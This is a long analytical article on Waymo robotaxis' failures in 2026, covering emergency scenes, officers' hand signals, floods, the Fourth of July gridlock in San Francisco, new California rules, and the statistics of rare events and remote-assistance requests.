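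To end the ban, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It will then review whether freeway driving can resume, but it has set no date. Because the requirement concerns what the cars can do themselves, a larger or faster remote assistance team would probably not be enough on its own.

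Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. They are a much better safeguard than a control centre when the software fails to recognise a situation, because a person in the car can see the cones and take over without waiting for the software to request help.

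## Emergency scenes and officers who direct traffic

During the traffic break on I-280, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding traffic back. On city streets, officers more often direct drivers with hand signals, sometimes overriding a working traffic light. Automated vehicles often fail to interpret these signals, which human drivers usually understand. A vehicle that stops to wait for clearer instructions can block an ambulance or a fire engine.

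### A mass shooting in Austin

A shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin on 1 March 2026 left four people dead, including the gunman, and 15 others injured. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route, according to Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service. He spoke at a council hearing on 29 April, The Austin Chronicle reported.

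According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the car was picking up a passenger near the scene. It had begun a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road with the ambulance behind it. In a bystander's almost two-minute video, a police officer arrives after about 30 seconds and scans a QR code on the side of the car with his phone to contact Waymo's specialists. About 30 seconds later, he gets into the driver's seat. Still in contact with Waymo, he takes nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode took less than three minutes.

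Axios attributes the stop to the car "balancing two things it was trying to do at once" but does not name them. One was presumably the U-turn. The other may have been making room for the ambulance, which would mean the car had detected the ambulance but found no acceptable way to move. That would resemble the school bus fault, where two sensible rules also conflicted, except that this time the car stopped.

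It is unclear whether the car sent a request for help before the officer contacted Waymo, because Axios describes only his contact and Waymo gave officials its detailed account in confidence. If it did, a remote assistant could have proposed a path to finish the turn or pull aside. The ADS would have had to check that path against a street full of people and vehicles moving unpredictably. The officer could see the street directly and drive off as soon as he had control.

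The ambulance service's spokesperson, Christa Stedman, said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" but that patient care did not suffer significantly. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, called the blockage an unacceptable operational failure. Both can be right, because the ambulance happened to have another way through. A short delay can also matter more for some patients than for others. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* considered whether the robotaxi company Cruise had contributed to the death of a crash victim in San Francisco. Two emergency physicians said a one-minute delay was unlikely to matter for someone so badly hurt.

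A second blockage that night lasted longer and involved more cars, but received less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets. Four or five Waymo cars stood in a line at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Fire and police staff tried for several minutes to wave the cars south. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the fire department, told the hearing that the traffic light cycled several times without the cars moving. They drove on only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

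This case is harder to explain than a car that obeys a light and ignores an officer, because cars following the light as usual should have left when it turned green. The software may have detected the emergency vehicles and people in the road and classified the junction as unsafe to enter. Alternatively, only the first car's software may have failed to work out how to proceed, and the others could not get past it. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, describes that pattern in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), saying "the rest turn into paperweights" when the first in a line of Waymos doesn't know what to do.

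Either way, the cars were able to drive. Firefighters had already signaled by hand that they could go, but the cars didn't move until someone called Waymo and told a person there. A remote assistant who looked at the cars' video before the call might also have kept them waiting, because a street full of ambulances looks like a place where a robotaxi should stay stopped.

### A fire beside the freeway

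In August 2025, a Waymo car on I-280 at Redwood City, south of San Francisco, could not follow other traffic away from a fire. Remote assistance did not solve the problem, and a police officer drove the car away.

Leaving a fire can require manoeuvres that are normally dangerous, such as turning round on a freeway or driving along the shoulder. The ADS can reject a path the assistant suggests, so even when the assistant has understood the scene correctly, the car could stay stuck if its software forbids the only way out. An officer then has to leave the fire response to drive the car.

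An operator could let remote assistants lift a specific restriction for a limited stretch of road, as in Majstorović and Diermeyer's system for passing a parked lorry. The operator would need strong evidence that the police had closed the road to normal traffic, since mistakenly allowing a vehicle to drive the wrong way on a freeway could kill people.

### What an officer's gesture requires

To obey a police officer's wave, an automated vehicle must detect the person, recognise that the movement is an instruction, decide whether this person has authority over traffic, and work out which vehicle the gesture is for. It must then turn the gesture into a manoeuvre and check that the way is clear. It must also recognise when the instruction ends, for example when the officer turns to face the cross street.

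Tandon and colleagues write that human drivers recognise authority from uniforms, gestures, flashing lights, barricades and temporary signs. Drivers also make eye contact and interpret what an officer is trying to achieve. Developers train automated vehicles mainly on ordinary traffic governed by fixed rules, so the software has few examples of these situations to learn from. Officers also improvise, and two officers may use different gestures to send a car the same way.

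Officers may direct hand signals at a human driver when the car has none. *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop* describes a passenger's video from Phoenix in which a motorcycle officer, at a road closed for a parade, signals to the people in the robotaxi to turn around. They can understand him but can't steer. If the software does not respond, the officer can't tell whether it has failed to detect him or is still working out a response.

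The person directing traffic may be a city worker at a junction or a bystander after a crash, rather than a police officer. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do when someone other than an officer waves it through a red light, or when it loses sight of the person directing traffic. A car that obeys only police uniforms would ignore people it should follow, but a prankster could send it through a red light if it obeyed anyone who waves.

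Hogan also imagines a police detour onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to drive. This could happen in California, where the DMV has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The officer's instruction would then conflict with the DMV's order, and the car might stop at the ramp with traffic behind it.

A remote assistant can help decide whether someone directing traffic has the authority to do so, since a person can often tell an officer from a bystander at a glance. Timing is more difficult, because the officer may have started waving the other street through by the time the assistant has looked at the video and answered "go". An instruction that stays valid as the officer's gestures change, such as "Yield to the policeman" from Tener and Lanir's list, avoids this problem only if the ADS can follow those gestures on its own.

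### Years of warnings and a recall

Austin police noticed the problem long before the shooting. Lieutenant William White told the April hearing that automated vehicles had been "struggling with human traffic control" since July 2023, and that they complied more with traffic signals than with officers. He was speaking about automated vehicles in general, so his remark does not show how Waymo's software developed over those years.

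Understanding AI reports that memos from San Francisco's fire department describe at least 68 occasions when self-driving cars interfered with first responders or behaved in ways that worried them. Some of the cars blocked narrow roads that fire engines needed.

Stopping reduces the risk of a collision but can still interfere with firefighters' work. Holmes described a Waymo car that entered a fire scene in Austin in October 2025 and backed over a hose. The hose then filled with pressurised water, and the car got stuck. A remote assistant can tell a car to pull aside, but a path that looks clear on video may cross a hose that the crew is about to fill.

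In late April 2026, Austin's public record of incidents contained 248 reports, covering collisions, near misses, stalled cars and failures to follow police directions since 2023. The city does not independently verify the reports. According to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), it also counts only reports made through 311, its public information line, or by its own departments. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often cars misread an officer, since a crew busy with a fire may not report a car that delayed it by half a minute.

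On 20 November 2026, Waymo announced a recall over how its cars handle junctions directed by hand. Hogan says Waymo's cars struggle when officers or city workers direct traffic, for example during a power cut or a busy event. The remedy is a software update, and the cars stay in service on ordinary streets in the meantime.

According to the recall, the fault is in the ADS. Better remote assistance could get a line of cars moving sooner, but each car would still stop first. This update is also harder to write than one for school buses, which have standard stop arms and lights, because there is no complete list of the ways a person might direct traffic.

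### Reaching the company

A responder who can't get an automated car to move out of the way can scan its QR code, phone the company's first-responder line or ask a dispatcher to call. Officers in Austin have also learned an informal method, knocking on the window of an empty car so that it calls support, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's research in city records.

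When the vehicle sends a request, the assistant gets live video and a specific question, but a telephone call starts with a person who has to explain which car is in the way and where it is. The Waymo employee then has to find that car in the fleet before looking at the scene. Scanning a code on the car should shorten this step, but an officer has to walk up to the car to do it, so a dispatcher across town can't use this method.

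A call has the advantage of working even when the ADS has not detected a problem, such as when a car drives into a fire scene. The caller can also supply facts that the car's cameras cannot show, such as which street the next ambulance will use. A remote assistant who responds only to the vehicle's request may find a path that is safe for the car but blocks the ambulance.

According to Futurism's *Beta Tested*, which also relays Fast Company's reporting, calls from San Francisco's transport control centre to Waymo have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, and one during the December blackout took 53 minutes. Waymo says it usually answers a car's own request for help within seconds, but that figure covers only the wait for an answer, while the 20 minutes cover the whole call.

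San Francisco made a similar complaint before Waymo became the city's main robotaxi company. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) mapped the communication channels between city staff and the companies, which ran through customer service, remote advisers and field teams. The city concluded that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation at the scene were much faster. City records showed that incidents with Cruise cars lasted from minutes to hours. Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted.

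### Who should move the car

At San Francisco's hearing in March 2026, the day after the Austin shooting, Mary Ellen Carroll of the Department of Emergency Management said that responders were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that city supervisors repeated the phrase. When Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo would free responders to help people in a crisis, Sam Cooper cited an online programme that had helped train 1,000 first responders in the city. Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do roadside assistance and was only offering to train them better for it.

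Waymo says first responders asked for the ability to switch off the ADS and move a car. It does not want moving cars this way to become the default and prefers its cars to leave the traffic lane on their own when they can. According to SFCTA, city officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that they rely too much on responders to remove disabled vehicles.

Training is still useful. In Austin, the officer knew what to do and had the car off the street about a minute and a half after he arrived. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies, and it publishes guides and a video for them. But even a trained officer has to leave other work to move the car, and at a mass shooting, an officer's time may be more valuable than a Waymo employee's.

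Bryant Walker Smith argues in a piece for Stanford CIS that emergency crews in places like Austin and San Francisco in effect subsidise the development and operation of robotaxis. The crews do work that would otherwise fall to the companies' own retrieval staff, and Waymo learns from the incidents where its software needs to improve. The subsidy also gives companies less reason to pay for more retrieval staff. However, even a well-staffed company could hardly have had someone on Nueces Street within 30 seconds, so responders will need some way to move a car regardless of who pays for it.

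Austin can do little to make Waymo take on more of the work. A 2017 Texas law bars cities from writing their own rules for automated vehicles. Under a 2025 law, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles authorises commercial operators and can suspend or revoke that authorisation. Waymo sent nobody to the April hearing. It said it had already answered the officials' questions about 1 March and told them about planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

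### California's law and the April 2026 rules

California now requires companies to meet some of these expectations. A state law, AB 1777, took effect in July 2026, and the DMV adopted new rules in April. Together, they require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and to respond to emergency geofences. They also let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to cite.

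The hotline rule deals with the most obvious failure of the December blackout, when dispatchers waited on hold, but it covers only the start of the call. An employee who answers within 30 seconds may still need many minutes to find the car, understand the scene and get the car moving. If that work takes up most of the average 20-minute call in San Francisco, answering faster will shorten the call only slightly. The company also needs people on the line who can act on a call.

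An emergency geofence is a map boundary around an area that the fleet must avoid. Unlike a call about a single car, it can prevent the next blockage. In Austin, companies are expected to close off an area of roughly 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) around a major emergency. On 1 March they did not do this quickly, and Patterson said the radius was "significantly smaller" than the city expected. The shortfall matters because area grows with the square of the radius, so a 500-foot boundary protects only a quarter of the area that a 1,000-foot one does.

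A geofence helps less with cars that are already inside it, because they have to leave through streets filling with ambulances, perhaps past officers whose gestures they cannot interpret. The car on Nueces Street was collecting a passenger near the scene, so it might have been inside the boundary from the start. It may be better for such cars to park at the kerb until responders say otherwise. An operator has to decide this in advance, because a remote assistant who receives several requests from one scene has little time to work out a policy.

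A notice of a violation can't clear a street, but it creates an official record of cars that didn't follow an officer's directions or entered a closed area, and the regulator can look for patterns in that record. This would be better than Austin's unverified reports, provided officers have time to write the notices.

The hotline and geofence duties concern how quickly people can reach the company and how quickly it acts. Neither requires a car to understand hand signals, so they don't address the fault behind Waymo's November recall. Mayor Daniel Lurie raised a related objection in a letter to California's transportation secretary, sent a few weeks after 4 July 2026. He wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" and asked that companies prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy their cars. According to KQED, he has little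 authority to set such standards himself.

There is little public evidence yet of how well companies comply. Hatlestad (2026) writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo redacts the length of stoppages from its filings with the CPUC. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and opposes the spread of robotaxis, but San Francisco has made the same complaint. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether blockages have become shorter since July. The 30-second rule is easier to check because a city's dispatchers can time their own calls, as San Francisco's did during the blackout.

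## Preparing for floods, storms, crowds and situations not yet met

An operator can look up a storm forecast or the date of a fireworks show days ahead, whereas a shooting or a fire comes without notice. Waymo had serious trouble with both storms and fireworks in 2026. Its cars drove into flooded streets in Texas and Georgia, and dozens of them stalled in the crowds around San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July.

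### Flooded streets in Texas and Georgia

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). The ADS had detected the danger but responded as if the water were a large puddle, where slowing down is enough.

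Waymo had an earlier warning on 4 April, when another of its empty cars got stuck in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive and had to be pulled out, Traffic Technology Today reports.

On the day of the San Antonio accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation ADS. Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane, and left the field for the cause blank. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and required an amended report describing it. The interim remedy changed where and when the cars drove but not what they did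 on reaching deep water, so it could work only if Waymo knew where the water would be.

On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell in Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater. Waymo said in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own internal triggers could take effect. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that only one car needed recovery, while "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid".

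Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was in one of the others. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. First it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove onto a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and got out by itself. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through easily.

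The first of these stops is the most worrying because the car was doing what an ADS is supposed to do when it cannot safely continue. A car park away from traffic is normally a good place to wait, but in heavy rain it may be lower than the road. Human drivers judge the depth of water partly by watching the vehicles ahead. A camera can also see those vehicles, but the car in the third stop apparently did not use this information.

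Knudsen says a customer service agent twice had to reverse the car out of the water manually. Taken literally, this describes remote driving, which Waymo says it doesn't do. But a remote assistant might have proposed a path backwards for the ADS to follow, which would look the same to a passenger.

Cars can also be too cautious about water. In early May, a Waymo car blocked traffic on North Lamar in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. If Waymo made its cars stop for water more often, it would prevent some accidents like the one in San Antonio but cause more blockages like this one. To reduce both, the company needs better estimates of water depth.

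Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after the flood, and two days later it paused service in Texas, where forecasters expected severe storms. The Washington Times (2026) lists the affected Texas cities as Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, though San Antonio had already been without service since late April. Waymo resumed service in Atlanta after a week.

### The Fourth of July in San Francisco

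The city had announced on 15 June that it would hold a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and it released a list of street closures within days, according to Underscore SF, a small local site that draws on SFGate. More than 100,000 people came. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* mentions advance planning and a geofence meant to manage traffic, but not who drew the boundary or what it required of Waymo's cars.

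In a letter to the state quoted by KQED, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymo cars struggled with the traffic and pedestrians even before the show began. By the end, cars were stopped in travel lanes with public shuttle buses trapped behind them. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that another line of stalled cars blocked Edie Road, which connects to a roundabout in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge.

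Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of battery while they waited, but did not say how many. A driverless electric car uses power even when it stands still, because its computers and sensors keep running. Tow trucks then had trouble reaching the dead cars through the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours.

It is hard to say how much of the congestion Waymo caused. Uber told city supervisors that at 9 pm, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or slower, twice as bad as on a busy Saturday during the Fleet Week air show in October 2025. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure does not show why traffic was slow. The city's own plans had also failed. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that a plan for dedicated bus lanes on Chestnut Street fell through and that an emergency blocked the express bus lane on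 Van Ness Avenue for part of the evening. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants to keep robotaxis away from major events, but he called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things".

The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures near the fireworks. SFGate, however, notes that the city had announced many of the closures weeks earlier. Both accounts could be true if police closed more streets during the evening. But an operator can expect some unplanned closures whenever 100,000 people leave one place, even if it can't know which streets will close.

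The same evening, a passenger filmed her Waymo driving into a junction where a large firework was burning in the road. The car tipped the firework over, and it shot projectiles at cars, homes and bystanders, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. An empty Waymo elsewhere in the city caught fire after driving over another firework. Nobody was hurt in either case. Illegal fireworks are common in San Francisco on that date, so Waymo could have predicted them that day, though not on which streets.

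Waymo promised to apply what it had learned but has not publicly named a specific change. Most of the proposals came from politicians. Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove they are ready for large events, keep disabled cars out of travel lanes, adapt routes in real time during emergencies and share live data with cities. California's rules on emergency geofences had taken effect three days before the fireworks. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) describes a California congressman's similar proposal for the whole country, which includes a two-minute limit for obeying a geofence.

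### Forecasts, calendars and withdrawal

Forecasts and lists of planned events are useful because they don't depend on what a car's sensors detect. A weather feed can keep cars away from a flood before any of them has to estimate its depth. After the December blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a region as having no power. It also told NHTSA in July that it had improved how it identifies planned roadworks.

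All of this information has gaps. A flood warning covers a wide area, but the dangerous water may fill only one underpass, and in Atlanta the flooding came before the warning. An operator can add local rain gauges and a record of which streets have flooded before, but neither would help with a burst water main on a dry day. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, but Waymo did not answer. Lists of roadworks are no more reliable. CBS News reported that cars entered closed freeway lanes again in November, after Waymo's changes, although it is not clear whether those closures were on any list.

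The safest response to a warning is to take the cars off the road. Waymo did this in Texas in May, out of what it called "an abundance of caution" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*, 2026). Pausing service works even if the software handles deep water badly, as long as the cars are parked before the storm arrives. But forecasts are often wrong about a particular city, so the operator will sometimes cancel thousands of rides for ordinary rain.

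Bryant Walker Smith considers withdrawing robotaxis acceptable as a short-term measure for some big events, but not as a permanent solution. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), his examples of people who might need a ride are a janitor going home at night and an emergency room technician trying to reach the hospital. A one-evening pause is a small inconvenience in a city with plenty of taxis and buses, but those alternatives may shrink if people come to rely on robotaxis, which would make a pause more disruptive.

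An operator can close part of its service area instead of pausing service completely. Waymo did this on 20 April, when it restricted service on faster roads at risk of flooding. On 4 July, the company could have stopped pick-ups inside the Presidio an hour before the show and offered them a mile away. It could also have required any car entering the area to have a high battery charge. An operator can take these measures without predicting which streets the police will close, but it needs to act early, because once the streets are full, cars told to leave cannot get out.

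### One car's discovery and the rest of the fleet

A fleet-wide alert, like the one that could have warned Waymo's cars about closed freeway lanes, would also work for floods. When the first car finds a flooded underpass, the car or its remote assistant can report the flood, and the operator can add it to every car's map within seconds.

Waymo's response to the San Antonio flood is a slower version of this. After one car encountered deep water, people at the company put new restrictions on every affected vehicle by the end of the day. That was fast enough to prepare for the next storm, but it would not have protected a second car approaching the same water ten minutes later.

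Even simple information about an obstacle may not reach the cars that need it. On 4 July, a disabled Waymo stood at Lake and Arguello streets, and several others waited in a line behind it instead of driving around, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers gradually realised that the cars weren't going to move and overtook them one by one. A broken-down vehicle is easy to mistake for one waiting in traffic, but this one belonged to the same company as the cars behind it, so the company could in principle have instructed them to treat it as a fixed obstacle.

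If one car mistakes a wet patch for a flood, an automatic alert could send the whole fleet down another street and cause a jam there. A remote assistant could confirm the first report before it spreads, and each alert should expire unless another car or a person renews it. A larger weakness of sharing alerts is that a person or system must recognise the problem first. Knudsen's car entered its second flood at normal speed, so it probably couldn't have sent an alert until it was already in the water.

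### Simulation, drills and local knowledge

Engineers can simulate a rare scene before a vehicle meets it on the road. They can alter a recorded drive, for example by adding a pedestrian, or have software generate a new scene. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive environments. It produces camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner) for scenes the fleet has seldom or never recorded. Waymo's examples included a tornado and a flooded residential street.

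Two months later, the car in San Antonio drove into a real flood. Waymo has not said whether engineers had tested this behaviour in the simulator, so the incident doesn't show that the simulator was useless. The car detected the water, so more practice at recognising floods might not have helped. Besides generating a realistic flood, engineers have to decide what the car should do at a given depth and score the simulated drive accordingly. If the simulator gets the force of moving water wrong, a car could pass the test with behaviour that fails on the street.

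Simulation is best for variations on something people have already thought of. Engineers can generate thousands of scenes with a firework in the road, in different places and weather, but only after a vehicle has met one or somebody has thought of the possibility.

Drills test the people and equipment involved in the response. Lurie's letter mentions reports on 4 July that the manual overrides, which let public safety staff move a car, "did not work as designed". San Francisco's transport agency has asked for such drills, and even one with a few firefighters and a single car might have found the fault beforehand if it had included a nearly empty battery and a crowded street. But drills follow a script that their organisers wrote, and they seldom involve hundreds of cars at once.

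Training can teach remote assistants some of what local drivers know, such as which underpasses flood quickly. KQED reported Waymo's claim that its assistants' location made no difference in the blackout. That may be right for a dark traffic signal, which looks much the same everywhere, but it is less convincing for a flood. Waymo checks its assistants' eyesight, driving history, criminal record and drug use, but none of these checks covers knowledge of a particular city.

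Moving the work to America would not solve the lack of local knowledge, because an assistant in Michigan knows no more about Atlanta's underpasses than one in Manila. Attaching local information to each request may work better than teaching every assistant about every city, because the training would take a long time and assistants would forget most of it. When a car sends a request about water under a bridge, the screen could show that the street flooded last year and that it has rained heavily for 20 minutes. The assistant would not need to remember the place, but someone would have to keep the notes accurate in every city.

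### The arithmetic of rare events

All these methods work best for situations that someone has anticipated. The number of unanticipated situations that remain depends on how often unusual situations occur and how many kinds there are.

Waymo's cars drove over 4 million miles a week in February 2026. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would come up 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 times a week, or about every two and a half weeks. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once in a thousand years. If there were a thousand different situations this rare, the fleet would meet one of them 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 times a week, or roughly every 25 minutes.

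A fleet can learn from these encounters. If they occur independently, the chance that a situation with rate r per mile has not appeared after n miles is e^(−rn). After ten weeks, or 40 million miles, this chance is e^(−4), or about 1.8%, for each of the thousand situations, so about 18 would still be unknown. After a year, practically none would be. Engineers would then know about the situations the fleet had met, though they might not have solved them.

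Many situations may be much rarer. Suppose the 400 weekly encounters come from 100,000 kinds of situation, each occurring once in a billion miles. The workload would be the same, but a year's driving covers only 208 million miles, so 81% of the kinds would not yet have appeared. In the following week, about 325 of the 400 encounters would be with situations the fleet had never met.

Statisticians say that a distribution has a heavy tail when its rare items together make up a large share of the total. In a simple invented example, the most common unusual situation occurs 100 times a week, the second 50 times, the third 33 times, and so on, with the situation at rank k occurring 100 ÷ k times. With 10,000 situations, the totals are:

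| Rank of the situations | Encounters a week, all together | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 293 | 29 |
| 11 to 100 | 226 | 2.5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 230 | 0.26 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 230 | 0.026 |

Solving the ten most common situations removes 293 encounters a week. Solving the next 90 removes another 226, and solving the 900 after that removes another 230. Progress therefore slows even if engineers work equally well throughout. No public data show what share of robotaxis' encounters comes from rare situations. One improvement can solve many situations at once. For example, a car that stays well away from any burning object doesn't need separate training for fireworks and for a blazing rubbish bin. General rules like this matter more as the remaining situations get rarer.

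Real encounters also cluster, as they did in the blackout, so an average of 400 a week may mean none in some hours and dozens in others.

### What a clean record proves

An operator's cars may be unable to handle a situation even if it has never caused them trouble. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often trouble might still occur. If trouble occurs at rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is again e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. After n miles without trouble, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3 ÷ n. At any higher rate, the chance of trouble occurring at least once in those miles would have been above 95%.

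If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week for a year without an event, the upper bound on the event's rate is 3 ÷ 208 million, or one in about 69 million miles. At the same weekly mileage, that rate would still mean three events a year. To show that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one, which would take 75 weeks.

The calculation assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Waymo changed its software several times in 2026, and a new release can bring back old faults or add new ones, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Strictly, the count should start again after every relevant change. The count also depends on the operator noticing each event. If a car drives past a hazard without recognising it and doesn't hit anything, the event may not be recorded.

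Total mileage is also sometimes the wrong measure of experience. For floods, an operator should count the miles its cars have driven in heavy rain or, better, the number of flooded roads they have encountered, because even a hundred million miles in dry weather are no evidence of how the cars handle floods.

### More cars and more cities

Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 vehicles in February to roughly the 4,488 covered by its November recall. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) gives the same recall figure. If each car drives as far as before, the weekly total rises to about 6 million miles. The fleet would then encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about every 12 days, and the thousand situations would produce about 600 encounters a week. The increase may be smaller, because weekly rides grew proportionally less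 than the fleet, from over 400,000 to over half a million. If mileage grew in proportion to rides, the weekly figures would be 5 million miles and 500 encounters.

Growth also lets a fleet learn faster. At 6 million miles a week, a situation that occurs once in a billion miles appears after about three years on average, compared with almost five at 4 million. But if mileage rises by half, the cars have to improve enough to cut difficult encounters per mile by a third just to keep the total number steady.

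New cities are harder to plan for because they add new situations as well as miles. Years of driving in Phoenix give a fleet little experience with Atlanta's underpasses or rising creeks in Texas. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying its cars to 15 American cities "and counting", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

If an operator starts with 100 cars in a new city and each drives as far as Waymo's average car did in February, together they will cover about 7 million miles in a year. If none of them has trouble with a purely local hazard, the rule of three gives a bound of one event in 2.3 million miles, about 30 times weaker than the bound from the whole fleet's mileage. If the hazard exists only in heavy rain, and 1% of the driving is in heavy rain, only about 70,000 of those miles count as evidence. If the city has had no serious flood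 since the cars arrived, even those miles provide almost no evidence of how the cars would handle one.

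## When a vehicle should ask

No operator can test every local hazard before its cars encounter it, so in each unclear situation the ADS must either act on its own choice or request assistance. A request guards against a mistake, but waiting for the answer also has drawbacks.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a wait

Let p be the probability that the vehicle's own choice is wrong, and q the probability that the choice is still wrong after a remote assistant has helped. Let E be the cost of an error and W the cost of waiting for the answer, in the same unit. Acting alone has an expected cost of pE, and asking has an expected cost of qE + W. Asking therefore pays when

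(p − q) × E > W, which is the same as p > q + W ÷ E

For example, if E is 10,000, W is 1 and q is 0.001, the threshold is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, so the car should ask when its own choice has more than about a 1 in 900 chance of being wrong. If congestion raises W to 20, the threshold rises to 0.003, or about 1 in 333. A car that estimates its risk of error at 0.002 should therefore ask on an empty street but go ahead in a traffic jam.

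Most of the lower threshold comes from q, the assistants' error rate. Halving the wait would lower the threshold only from 0.0011 to 0.00105, while halving q would lower it to 0.0006. Accuracy therefore matters more than speed here, although speed becomes more important when waiting has worse consequences.

If q exceeds p, asking does harm even when the answer is instant. One wrong answer, like the one about the school bus in Austin, doesn't show that q was above p, because even a sound policy sometimes leads to errors. A high p alone doesn't justify asking. For example, if neither the car nor the assistant can judge the depth of floodwater, q is about as high as p and asking doesn't help.

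W should include the harm to other people. Tandon and colleagues list a case from 2023 in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. An operator that counts only its passengers' lost time will set W too low, and its vehicles will ask for help too often.

Confirmation checks need a slightly different calculation, because a bad plan goes ahead only if the vehicle proposes it and the assistant approves it. Suppose assistants catch nine out of ten bad plans, and wrongly rejecting a good plan causes only a short delay. Then q is 0.1 × p, and with the same E and W a check is worthwhile when p is above about 0.00011. If W rises to 20, the threshold rises twentyfold to 0.0022. This helps explain why Waymo's checks suited a small fleet and why the company revised them after the San Francisco blackout.

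### Estimating the chance of being wrong

An operator can set E and W in advance for each type of situation, but the ADS has to estimate p for each scene. One way is to use the uncertainty of its own models. A neural network usually gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and evenly spread scores suggest that the network is uncertain. Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ.

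These scores can be treated as probabilities of error only after someone has checked them against results. In a calibrated network, about 99% of the choices made with 99% confidence are right. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) point out in *ENCP* that networks can be overconfident, and that their uncertainty estimates often get worse when conditions differ from the training data.

Another approach measures how much a scene differs from the training data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a version for two-armed robots that learns its alarm threshold only from normal runs. It needs no recordings of failures, which suits edge cases because an operator has few such recordings. But unusual scenes are often harmless, and a vehicle doesn't need to ask for help when it sees a van painted like a forest. The method can also miss dangerous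 scenes that look normal, since an empty freeway lane closed off by a row of cones may look much like any other empty lane.

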